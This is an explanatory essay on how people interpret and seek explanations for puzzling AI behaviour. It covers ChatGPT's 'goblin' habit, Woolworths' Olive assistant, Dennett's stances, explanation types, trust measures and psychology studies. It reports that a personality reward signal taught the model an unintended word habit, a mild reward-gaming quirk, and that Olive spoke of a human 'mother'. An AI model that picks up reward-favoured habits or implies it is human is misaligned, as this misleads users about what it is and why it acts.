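# How people interpret AI behaviour they cannot explain, and whether they seek explanations

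## What it means for AI behaviour to be unexplained

AI systems often produce results that the people using them cannot explain. For example, a chatbot may change to an odd subject, or a lender's software may reject an application that looked sound. Such behaviour is unexplained for anyone who does not know its cause, even if someone else does. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction study how people respond. An observer may assume there is a cause, guess at one, ask about it or move on without asking, and may end up trusting the system more or less.

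ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" is a well-documented case. For example, it might tell someone asking about a spreadsheet error that a "little goblin" was hiding in column F. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT's tone had become oddly familiar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for a count of those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

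That user's first reaction is surprise. Researchers call this an expectation violation, which means any mismatch, for better or worse, between what a person expected of a system and what it did. One goblin may seem charming, but when goblins keep appearing, the user begins to think that something must be causing them.

People then guess at the cause. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* records some guesses about OpenAI's published instructions for Codex, its coding agent, which forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless the user's question clearly called for it. Gizmodo's writer wondered whether the words were planted markers for detecting attacks on the system, decided that they were too alike for that, and thought the model was using "goblin" roughly as a person uses "thingy". Other people suggested that OpenAI was doing it for attention. A Google employee,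 Barron Roth, appears to have searched his own chat logs for the word. Many more people only joked about a "Goblin Mode". By the time Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that it "really isn't a marketing gimmick", some onlookers had already judged the company's motives.

### Who knows the cause

Whether it helps to ask for an explanation depends on who, if anyone, has one. Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, has an AI assistant called Olive that talks to customers on the phone. Early in 2026, one customer gave Olive a date of birth and was told that Olive's mother was born in the same year. Another heard about the mother's angry voice. The callers did not know why, but Woolworths did. It explained in a statement, reported in RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), that a member of staff had written the birthday lines several years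 earlier to make Olive more personable. A caller who assumed the language model had made them up would therefore have been wrong. According to Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’*, the likely mechanism was an old decision tree (a fixed set of if-this-then-that rules) that matched anything resembling a birthdate with a "fun fact".

For several months, nobody could have explained the goblins to a user. OpenAI's staff had seen the numbers in November but didn't know the cause. They found it only when they looked again after the numbers had jumped further with GPT-5.4.

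Some of a model's behaviour is due to chance, and may not be fully explainable even by someone who knows everything about the model. Language models usually pick each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can produce a reply that mentions a goblin one time and not the next. An engineer might explain why "goblin" had so much weight, but a random number unrelated to goblins settled the draw. A single reply can therefore be only partly explained. OpenAI's eventual explanation accounts for the model's habit of mentioning goblins, but not for why a particular user got one in a particular reply.

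Developers can be as unable as their customers to explain what an AI system does, even though they built it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software, where a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. When a generative model summarises a financial document, he writes, even its developers cannot say exactly what led it to one wording rather than another. Developers write a training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs come closer to example texts or earn a higher score. The finished model's habits are spread across those numbers, with no labels to show which numbers produce which habit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, similarly describes how and why such models come to behave in certain ways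 as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

The goblins show how a model can pick up a habit that no one intended. OpenAI had offered a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT and trained the model for it with a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Staff then compared the scores of training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward scored the versions with creature words higher. The habit had also spread to replies without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy training, and describes a loop in which text the model had written, goblins included, went back into later training data. An engineer reading the code would not have found the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before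 staff traced the cause, so OpenAI added the ban in Codex.

### Three stances towards a chess computer

OpenAI's account and the users' guesses differ in accuracy, but they are also different kinds of explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) drew the relevant distinction in *Intentional Systems* by asking how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move.

Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's move. From the physical stance, a person starts with the machine's physical state and traces the energy through the circuits until the move is printed. Dennett thought this was pointless labour for chess, but it is the only stance from which anyone can predict a malfunction, and people do take it when the machine is not plugged in. From the design stance, a person works from the program. If they know what each part is for, they can follow the instructions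 to the move, as long as nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, a person ignores the insides and asks which move would be best, given the goal of winning, the rules, and the information the computer has about the position. Dennett called this stance intentional because it treats the computer as if it had beliefs and desires.

Explanations divide along the same lines. A physical explanation cites the state of the hardware. A functional explanation, such as OpenAI's account of the Nerdy reward, cites how people designed, trained or programmed the system to work. "It likes goblins" is an intentional explanation. So is "they are doing it for attention", but it attributes the intention to the company using the model. The difference affects what people conclude, because a quirk of the model calls for a different reaction than a stunt by the company.

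Dennett regarded the choice of stance towards a chess computer as practical and did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it. In 1971 he already considered the best chess programs too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as the only workable one.

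However, that stance is weakest when behaviour is odd, because it assumes that the system is well designed for its goals, and a strange answer is some evidence that it isn't. Dennett observed that people do not stop assuming someone is rational at the first failure. When somebody acts unexpectedly, we first suppose that he did not hear, does not know English, or wants something other than we thought. The same habit would lead a caller to wonder what Olive was trying to achieve by talking about a mother, when the useful thing to look for was a script. Dennett was describing common sense and ran no experiment to test his observation.

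### The kinds of explanation on offer

A user who does ask may get one of several things, and a small example helps to keep them apart. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that decides by a points rule whether a patient with chest pain sees a heart specialist the same day:

score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

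Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and a patient who scores 2 or more goes through. For example, a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG, raised troponin and no other obvious cause scores 2.5, so she goes through.

*Feature attribution* divides the result among the inputs. Here the shares can be read directly from the rule, with 1.0 for the ECG, 1.0 for the troponin and 0.5 for age. A large model has no such short rule, so attribution methods have to estimate the shares, for instance by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. Users often see these estimates as highlighted words or coloured regions of an image.

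A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have altered the outcome. If this patient's troponin had been normal, her score would have been 1.5 and she would have waited. In the standard example, from lending, the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been higher. Counterfactuals and attributions can differ even for a rule as simple as the clinic's. Age added half a point to the patient's score, so an attribution includes it. But if she had been younger, her score would still have been 2.0 and the decision the same, so a counterfactual explanation would include age only if another factor changed too.

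Chatbots can also supply *their own stated reasoning*, a paragraph of text that gives grounds for the answer. In the imagined clinic, a chat assistant recommends the fast track and cites the patient's age and ECG. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, and the assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues object that such an answer gives the staff nothing definite to check, whereas each term in the points rule has a fixed effect. The text can also sound sensible without naming what actually produced the recommendation.

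The remaining kind is *findings from inside the model*. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity, called features, that go with a recognisable concept, and try to work out how those patterns affect the output. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, an older example, describes many millions of features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, some related to the abstract idea of "inner conflict". Pafla and colleagues accept that such work can help with analysis and debugging, but they object to presenting it to users as the model's reasons, because the researchers often supply the concepts, which can then be mistaken for the model's own.

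OpenAI's account of the goblins fits none of these. It is a history of how the model acquired a tendency, pieced together from word counts and reward scores, and it applies to millions of replies at once. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes global understanding, of how a system works in general, from local understanding, of a particular decision. An explanation that provides one may not provide the other. A good explanation also depends on its audience. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a physician who explains a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to the patient.

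### Trust, reliance and suspicion

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what one needs of it. Researchers measure it by asking people for ratings. At a minimum, Hoffman and colleagues write, a scale can consist of two questions, one about trust (do you trust the machine's outputs?) and one about reliance (would you follow its advice?). The second question still only collects a statement about what the person would do. Reliance proper is acting on the output, and to measure it researchers have to watch behaviour. They can count how often people accept a recommendation, or how often they drop their own correct answer for the system's wrong one. With numerical estimates they can compute how far a person moves:

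reliance = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (system's estimate − first estimate)

A person who first estimates 100, sees the system's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway and scores 0.5. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, an employee may rate a tool as untrustworthy but follow it all day because checking its output takes too long.

Timing also affects the measurement. Hoffman and colleagues found that existing scales measured trust once, at the end of a task, as if it were fixed, and they recommend measuring it repeatedly. They describe a hypothetical user who starts out sceptical, gains well-founded trust from a good explanation, and then sees the system misclassify an image in a way no human would. She may then doubt every classification, including the many that are correct. A single rating at the end would miss these changes.

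Suspicion is the belief that a hidden motive or intervention may lie behind what a system does. It is easy to confuse with low trust. A Woolworths customer who has caught Olive quoting an old price may stop believing its prices without suspecting anyone of anything. A programmer can suspect that the goblins are a publicity stunt and still use Codex for work, because the code runs. A questionnaire that measures only how reliable people think a system is will therefore not detect suspicion. Researchers have to ask directly whether people think somebody is concealing something or steering the output, or let them explain the event in their own words and count the answers that involve a hidden purpose.

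### Wanting to know and trying to find out

A person can say that she would like an explanation without doing anything to get one. Researchers can easily measure this stated wish by asking her to rate how much she wants to know why the system did what it did, and giving a high rating takes her no effort. Explanation-seeking means doing something to learn why an event happened, such as clicking a "why?" button, typing a follow-up question, paying, waiting, or going through records. Researchers measure it by offering people the chance to do this and recording who takes it, ideally when it requires some time or money.

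Hoffman and colleagues designed a short checklist of reasons people ask for an explanation. Its options include wanting to know what the AI will do next, wanting to know why it did not decide otherwise, and having been surprised and wanting to know what one missed. The checklist goes only to people who have asked, so researchers can use it to sort those people's motives but not to study people who wondered without asking. Among those who noticed the goblins, Roth checked his logs and Gizmodo wrote to OpenAI, which did not reply. The people making Goblin Mode jokes may have been just as curious, but a measure of explanation-seeking would count them as not having asked.

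## The presumption that there must be an explanation

The people who joked about goblins and the people who searched their chat logs probably shared the assumption that something was causing ChatGPT to use the word. Philosophers call the general form of this assumption the Principle of Sufficient Reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) gives a simple version, that for every fact there must be a sufficient reason why it is so. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz named the principle, though many scholars think Spinoza had already built his philosophy around it. Anyone who accepts it without restriction denies that there are brute facts, which are facts with no explanation.

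In the encyclopedia's example, you pay five dollars a pound for cucumbers at a market stall, then hear the seller ask the next customer for one dollar and the one after for ten. You might decide that she is discriminating, out of her mind, or running a psychology experiment. These guesses are very different, but each gives a reason for the difference in price. Two people who type the same question into a chatbot and get different answers are in a similar position.

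Philosophers still argue over whether the principle is true, and attempts to prove it have mostly failed. On a strong version, it is true in every possible world, while on a weak version it is true of ours but could have been false. Some treat it as a claim about the world, which a single fact with no explanation would refute. Others treat it as a rule of inquiry, which requires people to keep looking when they find no apparent explanation for a fact. An engineer tracing a bug follows this rule whether or not she believes the principle is true. Psychologists can study how far people assume the principle without settling whether it is true.

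### Existing, knowable and worth knowing

The belief that there must be a reason is easy to confuse with the beliefs that we could find it and that it would be worth knowing. A customer who heard Olive, the Woolworths phone assistant, mention its mother could believe that the remark had a cause, doubt that anyone at the company remembered it, and have no interest in finding out. If a researcher asked her only whether she wanted an explanation, she would say no, and the researcher could not distinguish her from someone who thought the remark had no cause.

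Partington, Vesga and Nichols separated these judgements in *The Principle of Sufficient Reason in ordinary cognition*, which reports four studies with 1,007 participants in the United States. None of the studies was about AI. The team later published *No brute facts* in *Cognition*. *Is the cosmological argument intuitive?* (Nichols and Steinberg, 2025) describes the group's questions and findings in more detail.

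Participants rated how far they thought there "has to be an explanation for anything that happens", and they tended to agree. This is weak evidence by itself, because people can agree with a general statement without ever applying it. The researchers therefore also asked about particular facts, such as that balloons lose helium. Participants who said they accepted this fact then rated the statement "There must be an explanation or reason why balloons lose helium", and again they tended to agree.

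The researchers used cases such as Stonehenge to test whether people distinguish between an explanation existing and our being able to know it. Participants agreed more strongly that there must be a reason why ancient people built the monuments than that we can know the reason. To test whether people value having an explanation, the researchers showed participants a woman smiling as she held a dog. Participants thought that her enjoyment must have an explanation, but gave low ratings when asked whether we should try to find it, whether it would be good to know, and whether it would be worth the effort. Nichols and Steinberg report the direction of these differences but not their size.

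In the last study, participants still tended to say that each fact must have an explanation, even though the team sampled the facts from random Wikipedia entries. The team did this because researchers who pick their own examples may pick facts that invite explanation, such as a balloon sinking. Nichols also has unpublished data from adults in New Delhi with little or no formal education, who answered in the same way. This suggests that the tendency isn't just something Americans learn in science lessons.

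In everyday English, "must" often marks a confident guess, as in "the lights are off, so they must be out". A participant who agrees that there must be an explanation may therefore mean only that she is sure there is one. This difference matters to Nichols and Steinberg, who criticise much of the earlier research on children for showing that children expect explanations without showing that they think explanations are necessary.

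Their own test suggests that adults don't regard the principle as a necessary truth. They asked 187 American adults whether there could be a universe where some things have no explanation for their existence. The average answer leaned slightly towards "yes" but did not differ significantly from the midpoint of the scale (t(186) = 1.22, p = 0.2). The same people tended to reject a universe in which 1 does not equal 1 (t(186) = −5.16), so they were willing to call something impossible. An average near the midpoint could mean that most people were unsure or that they were divided. Either way, the result fits the weak version of the principle better than the strong one. The weak version is enough for someone to presume that a chatbot's puzzling behaviour has an explanation.

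People can also be sure an explanation exists without having any idea what it is. In another of Nichols and Steinberg's studies, 36 participants agreed both that God exists and that there must be an explanation for this "even if we cannot know it". When asked what the explanation might be, half chose "I have no guesses." In a further study, the researchers asked 49 religious participants directly what explains God's existence, and a few gave up the assumption that there is an explanation. One wrote that God has no reason for existing and "just is". Agreement on a rating scale may therefore be less firm than it looks, at least for a question this hard.

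### Children and hidden causes

Questionnaires record what people say they assume. An experiment used a toy that worked only some of the time to test whether the assumption that there must be an explanation affects what preschoolers do.

*Causal Determinism and Preschoolers' Causal Inferences* (Schulz, Sommerville and Gopnik, 2005) distinguishes the belief that every event has a cause from the stronger belief that a cause always produces its effect, so that if a switch works only sometimes, something else must be interfering. The experiment with the toy tested the stronger belief, and a chatbot that gives different answers to the same prompt in effect tests it too.

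The experimenter showed 32 children, aged between three and a half and five and a half, that pushing a switch lit up a box, and that the switch stopped working if she took a metal ring off the box. With the ring back on, a second adult pushed the switch eight times. The box lit up every time for half the children and only twice for the other half. The experimenter then opened her hand to reveal a small flashlight the children had not seen before, put it on the table, and asked each child to stop the switch from working.

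Every child had seen that removing the ring would do it, and none had seen the flashlight do anything. Of the 16 children whose box had worked every time, 14 removed the ring and two used the flashlight. Of the 16 whose box had worked only sometimes, 15 pointed the flashlight at the toy. The experimenter had revealed the flashlight to both groups in the same way, so the reveal alone can't account for the difference. The second group seem to have decided that something had been blocking the switch, and that the flashlight hidden in her hand was a good candidate.

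The children were right that the failures had a hidden cause, but it was the switch, which lit the box only if someone pushed it all the way. In a second experiment, 16 more children saw the unreliable toy, and the experimenter then mentioned that a partial push would not work. Only four chose the flashlight. Given an ordinary explanation for the failures, most of these children did not act as if there were a hidden one.

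The third experiment tested whether children object to irregularity in general or only to irregular causes. Pressing a purple button appeared to turn a picture of a flower red, and pressing a green button appeared to turn a picture of a moon yellow. Then the moon turned blue, a colour that neither button had produced. If the green button was responsible, it must turn the moon sometimes yellow and sometimes blue. Children preferred to attribute the change to the purple button, which they had never seen affect the moon. Another group saw the same display, but the experimenter described the buttons as lights on a timer that merely came on at the same time as the pictures. Those children tended to match the blue moon with the green light. Children therefore accepted an unreliable association, but avoided an unreliable cause if there was another candidate.

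Schulz and Sommerville published this work in a journal as "God Does Not Play Dice". MIT News' *Scientists show that children think like scientists* sums it up by saying that preschoolers are convinced that perplexing and unpredictable events can be explained. That claim is broader than the toy experiments can support, because they involved small groups and simple machines, and the children had a hidden cause available. Children as young as two can also learn about causes that work only some of the time, so the preschoolers showed a preference for reliable causes, not an inability to imagine unreliable ones.

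In *Must there be an explanation?*, Flanagan, Vesga and colleagues (2023) showed 80 children aged six to nine statements about psychology, biology, nature, physics, religion and the supernatural, and asked whether each one must have an explanation. Children of all ages said yes. When asked about coincidences, the seven- to nine-year-olds said that these don't have to have an explanation, while the six-year-olds said they must.

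*Science demands explanation, religion tolerates mystery*, by Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo, describes a study by Woolley and Cornelius in which children and adults judged the claim that there was "no way to explain" various events. Some were mundane, such as a dog waking from sleep, and others extraordinary, such as a dog waking after a vet had pronounced it dead. Few people endorsed the claim, but children under eight did not clearly reject it. They may still have presumed that there was an explanation, since "no way to explain" can also mean just that nobody could give one. The eight- and nine-year-olds and the adults found the claim more acceptable for the extraordinary events than for the mundane ones.

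### Where people demand less

Liquin and colleagues measured whether people think something is worth explaining, more than whether they think an explanation exists. They took 70 "why" questions from the website Answers.com, ten from each of seven subjects. About half of their 208 American participants rated how much each question "demands explanation" on a seven-point scale. The others saw each question with the answer "It's a mystery" and rated how good an explanation that was.

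| Subject | Demand for explanation, compared with science | Acceptance of "It's a mystery", compared with science |
|---|---|---|
| Health | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Mathematics | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Psychology | 0.71 lower | 0.94 higher |
| Philosophy | 0.75 lower | 1.14 higher |
| Religion | 1.39 lower | 1.81 higher |
| The supernatural | 1.57 lower | 1.88 higher |

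Belief affected the gap in demand for explanation between science and religion, but did not fully account for it. Someone who doubts that there are demons has little reason to ask why they are so powerful, and among the most religious quarter of participants, the gap shrank from 1.39 points to 0.73. A gap also remained in later studies in which the researchers controlled for people's confidence in each claim or compared only claims that they held with equal confidence.

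People can have a low demand for an explanation and still think that one exists. Participants in the studies that Nichols and Steinberg review said that God's existence must have an explanation, although people tolerate mystery in religion. Liquin and colleagues' figures for psychology may matter more for AI, because the questions were about human behaviour, such as why people get addicted to computer games. If the pattern carries over, a user who thinks of a chatbot's odd remark as behaviour might demand an explanation less than one who thinks of it as a technical fault. This is only a guess, since Liquin and colleagues did not ask about machines.

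Value judgements are a clearer exception, because here researchers did ask whether an explanation must exist. *Explaining value* reports four studies in which adults were less willing to say that there must be an explanation for claims about moral and aesthetic value than for descriptive claims. Nichols and Steinberg add that the difference is largest for aesthetic claims. Claims about people's emotional responses gave different results from claims about value, so it matters whether a question is about a poem being beautiful or about readers being moved by it. Complaints about chatbots often combine description with value judgement. Someone who says "It made a tasteless joke about my surname" is both describing an event and judging it, and may presume that there is an explanation for the joke without presuming that there is one for its being tasteless.

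### When part of the cause is a random draw

The random draw behind each word of a chatbot's reply makes language models a difficult case for the presumption. The weights in that draw come from scores, written z, which the model gives to the candidates. The software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of candidate i. The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all candidates makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring candidate is nearly always chosen, and a high temperature reduces those differences.

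Suppose a question has only two possible replies, an ordinary one and an odd one, and the software chooses between them in a single draw. (A real reply takes many draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of each draw.) The ordinary reply has a score 3.89 higher than the odd one, and the temperature is 1. Since exp(3.89) is about 49, the ordinary reply is 49 times as likely, so the odd one has a probability of 1 in 50, or 0.02. If a million people ask the question, about 20,000 will get the odd reply. The developer can predict this total quite precisely. Its standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, which is 140, so the total will almost always be between 19,600 and 20,400.

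Suppose that each of the 20,000 asks why. They could be asking why the model gives this reply 2% of the time, and that question has a substantial answer. Part of the answer is the scores, which come from training. OpenAI's account of the goblins is an explanation of this sort. Another part is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the ordinary reply would be 2,401 times as likely as the odd one, and about 416 people in the million would see the odd one. At a temperature of 2, the ordinary reply would be seven times as likely, and 125,000 people would see the odd one.

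But a user may want to know why she got the odd reply when a colleague who typed the same words did not. The software drew a number between 0 and 1 for each of them and gave the odd reply if the number was below 0.02. Hers was 0.013 and her colleague's was 0.6. The scores and the temperature were the same for both, so only the draw explains why she was one of the 20,000 who got the odd reply.

A reply like hers usually has an explanation, so it is not a brute fact. Computers normally produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who had the seed and the details of the procedure could work out why 0.013 came up. The company could do this if it had kept the records. The explanation would be almost useless to her, though, because it would have nothing to do with her question and would not help her predict the next reply.

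The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument that some readers find in Spinoza. If one simple cause could have two different effects, nothing would explain the difference between them. So when what looks like one cause produces two effects, we should conclude that it has parts and that different parts produced each effect. The preschoolers with the unreliable toy reasoned in a similar way. The argument holds for the chatbot, because its reply does have two causes, the model and the random number. Someone who concludes that something differed between her case and her colleague's is therefore right, and is mistaken only if she decides that it must have been something about her.

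Two people who type the same words into a commercial chatbot may not be giving the model the same input, because the chatbot may also take account of earlier conversations or saved preferences. A user can't tell from a single reply whether it was caused by a hidden difference of this kind or was just an unlikely result of random sampling.

Trying again can mislead her further. Suppose all 20,000 people rephrase the question, and the new wording doesn't change the probabilities. About 19,600 of them will get the ordinary reply, and could reasonably believe that the old wording caused the odd one. The other 400 will get the odd reply again, and may be even surer that it was meant for them. A user would need to repeat the same question many times to see that the odd reply appears about once in fifty attempts whatever she does.

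### The missing experiment with AI

All the experiments so far concern ordinary facts, toys, religion or questions from a website. No published experiment appears to have asked people whether an AI output must have an explanation. They would plausibly say yes, given the breadth of the Wikipedia sample. But if seven-year-olds already accept that coincidences need not have an explanation, adults who know that chatbots use random sampling might accept the same of some replies.

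*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), a study of apps that check medical symptoms, also warns against assuming that AI systems explain things the way people do. We often take for granted that people should explain themselves, but whether an AI needs to is still debated. Current AI explanations also mostly answer "how" questions, while people tend to prefer answers to "why" questions. These points concern what explanations AI systems should give, and someone who thinks a chatbot owes her no explanation could still be certain that there is one.

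A suitable experiment could adapt the questions that Partington and colleagues used. Participants would see an odd reply and confirm they accept that the chatbot gave it. They would then rate whether there must be an explanation, whether it is possible to know it, and whether it would be worth finding out. Half would answer about "why the chatbot gives this reply to 2% of users", and the other half about "why it gave this reply to Anna and not to Ben, who asked the same thing". Within each half, some would first learn how the random draw works and pass a short test on it. If people presume there is an explanation even when the outcome is due to chance, learning about the draw should make little difference to their answers about Anna.

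The researchers would also need comparison items, such as a shop assistant who gives an odd answer and a die that lands on six. People can correctly say that there is an explanation for the six, because it resulted from the way somebody threw the die. Agreeing that the reply Anna received must have an explanation would therefore not show that they had misunderstood anything. The researchers would have to ask a follow-up question about what kind of explanation people had in mind, with options that include Anna's wording, her past use of the chatbot, a decision by the company and chance.

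An adult version of the flashlight test could avoid relying on ratings. Participants would see the results of fifty identical requests, one of which produced the odd reply, along with details such as the time of day and the browser. They could then spend part of their payment to change one detail before the next request, or keep the money if they thought no change would help. Participants who had just learned about the random draw would correspond to the children who heard about the half-pushed switch. If they kept their money more often than the others, that would suggest that adults, too, stop looking for a hidden cause once they have an ordinary explanation.

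## What prompts people to want an explanation

People who presume that everything has an explanation still ask about very little. *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2020) gives the examples of a tree that is 57 feet tall and a conference room with an odd number of chairs. Most of us would agree that there is a reason for the number of chairs but would never think to ask what it is. We might ask about the tree if all the trees around it were 56 feet tall, or if we believed the species never grew above 50 feet.

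Users of AI systems are selective too. Someone who reads forty chatbot replies in a day may wonder only about the wording of the one that mentions a goblin. The obvious reason is that it surprised her. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, argue that this is usually why non-experts ask for explanations. In their example, a household robot puts a birthday cake out on the patio, and its owner asks why. "The cake needs to be kept cool" would be true, but she already knows that. She expected to find the cake in the fridge and is asking why it isn't there, so the answer she needs is that it was too big to fit.

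Spillner and colleagues support this with examples and earlier research, including a survey from which Liao and others concluded that non-experts most often want a particular output explained because it surprised them. However, Liao and others surveyed people who build AI products, so their findings are evidence of what those product builders believe about users.

### Looking back and looking ahead

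Liquin and Lombrozo think that surprise only partly explains explanation-seeking curiosity, the state that motivates people to look for an explanation. Some possible triggers, such as surprise and novelty, depend on how an event compares with what a person already believes. Others depend on what she would gain from an answer. She might learn something about the event, learn something that applies to other cases, or benefit from an expert's knowledge. If curiosity is well adjusted to these benefits, people should be most curious when they expect to get them.

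Surprise and expected learning can differ even for a single event. Suppose a user gets an odd reply from a chatbot and thinks it equally likely that her wording caused it or that the model has a habit of replying like this. With two equally likely possibilities, her uncertainty is 1 bit. An engineer who always knows the cause could remove all of it. If her only source names the right cause three times out of four, she can expect to gain much less:

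expected gain = 1 − [−0.75 × log₂(0.75) − 0.25 × log₂(0.25)] = 0.19 bits

She would learn nothing from a source that guesses at random. The reply is equally surprising in all three cases, so if her curiosity depended only on surprise, she would be equally curious no matter whom she could ask.

Liquin and Lombrozo compared the triggers using forty "why" questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, such as why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them. None was about AI. Each of 195 American adults saw eight of the questions, rated their curiosity about each, and made 13 other judgements about it. They then chose three of the eight questions and read the answers, so the study measured both how curious people said they were and which explanations they chose to read.

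The table shows which judgements helped to predict each one after the researchers had taken account of the other twelve.

| Judgement | Helped predict stated curiosity | Helped predict the answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The answer would teach me something new | yes | yes |
| There is something to learn from the answer, even if I already know it | yes | no |
| The answer would be useful to me in future | yes | no |
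| The fact is surprising | yes | yes |
| I am not confident that I know the answer | yes | yes |
| Answering correctly takes special expertise | yes | no |
| The fact does not fit my beliefs about the world | yes, but with less curiosity | no |
| The fact is new to me | no | no |
| The answer would reveal a real pattern | no | no |
| The answer is likely to be complex | no | no |
| The answer would also apply to similar cases | no | no |
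| I can easily imagine the fact being otherwise | no | no |
| The fact is a negative one | no | no |

The three strongest predictors of curiosity were all expectations about the answer: whether it would teach the participant something, whether there was anything to learn from it, and whether it would be useful. Surprise also predicted curiosity. A "no" in the table does not necessarily mean that a judgement is unrelated to curiosity, because many of the judgements overlap. Novelty, for example, predicted curiosity when the researchers tested it by itself.

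Two philosophical accounts of what needs explaining predicted participants' curiosity poorly. According to one, an event needs an explanation if it does not fit our beliefs about the world, and according to the other, if we can easily imagine things having gone differently. Participants were slightly less curious about facts that did not fit their beliefs, perhaps because they doubted those facts were true and so saw nothing to explain. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that somebody had already thought all of these questions worth posting, so the philosophers' criteria might still separate them from questions that nobody asks.

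They therefore ran another study that included questions generated from a database of word relations, such as "Why are dogs a type of canine?" The main predictors were similar, and the philosophers' criteria still did poorly.

### From curiosity to choosing an answer

Stated curiosity predicted which answers people chose to read. A curiosity rating one standard deviation higher raised the odds of choosing that answer by 69%. But the other judgements predicted curiosity much better than they predicted choices. Backward-looking judgements accounted for 21% of the variation in curiosity, and adding forward-looking judgements raised this to 51%. The corresponding figures for choices were 5% and 9%. Usefulness, one of the best predictors of stated curiosity, did not separately predict which answers people chose.

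An earlier paper by the same pair found a similar link. For *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2018), 72 adults rated how strongly each question "demands an explanation" and then chose three of eight answers. Each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the odds of choosing an answer by about 20%, so the odds for a question with a rating of 7 were about three times those for one with a rating of 1. (The paper's text gives the increase per point as 120%, which does not match its own regression coefficient of 0.18.)

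In both experiments, the answers were free and participants had to choose exactly three, so they read three whether they wanted none or all eight. Their choices show which explanations people prefer, but not whether they would have looked for any without being offered them.

### When the fact itself is strange

Ice cubes and pencils are familiar, so they are unlikely to surprise people. An odd reply from a chatbot may be more like the material in one of Liquin and Lombrozo's later experiments, which used questions Reddit users had posted under photographs. One photograph showed two dogs on a snowy hill, and a user had asked why only one was on a leash.

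The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding ratings that tend to rise and fall together, to reduce the judgements to three groups: learning, using the answer elsewhere, and surprise and novelty. They then tested how much of the variation in curiosity each group accounted for by itself.

| Questions | Learning | Use elsewhere | Surprise and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain Like I'm Five and word relations | 20% | 18% | 6% |
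| Explain Like I'm Five, new set | 31% | 8% | 11% |
| Photographs | 19% | 6% | 23% |

Surprise and novelty mattered most for the photographs, although learning still contributed. Surprise may matter more for odd AI outputs than the experiments with familiar facts suggest, if those outputs resemble the photographs.

All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not make some facts more surprising, or some answers more useful, to see whether curiosity rose. It is also uncertain whether surprise comes before the search for an explanation. Liquin and Lombrozo cite Foster and Keane's theory that surprise reflects how hard something is to explain. On this view, the user who reads about a goblin in column F first tries to make sense of it, and is surprised because she can't. Her surprise would then be a result of looking for an explanation as well as a reason to keep looking.

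### Two, five or ten matches

Researchers in human-computer interaction noticed long ago that users want only some of the information a system could give them. In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey described four context-aware applications, which act on what their sensors detect, and asked people what they would want to know about them. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) went further by running an experiment with a dating site that created a mismatch between expectation and result.

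*To explain or not?*, a press release from Penn State, where some of the researchers work, describes an experiment with 227 single people in the United States. The researchers recruited them for smartmatch.com, a site they had made up. Participants answered typical dating questions about their interests and the traits they found desirable. The site told them that it would provide ten potential matches and normally picked out five as "Top Picks". Some participants then saw five top picks, with a message confirming that this was the norm. Others saw two or ten, with a message that five was typical but that the system had found a different number this time.

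The researchers combined each of these three results with a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none, which made nine groups of about 25 people each. The journal abstract and the press release agree about the people who got too few matches, but not about the others.

| Top picks shown | Abstract by Sun and colleagues | Press release by Penn State |
|---|---|---|
| Two | a detailed explanation raised trust | users needed a detailed explanation |
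| Five, as promised | a concise explanation worked better | users trusted the system without an explanation |
| Ten | a detailed explanation raised trust | a simple explanation raised trust |

The abstract comes from the peer-reviewed article, so it is more reliable where the two texts conflict. It reports the same pattern for how well people felt they understood the system. Neither text gives average trust scores for the nine groups, so it is unclear how much trust differed between them.

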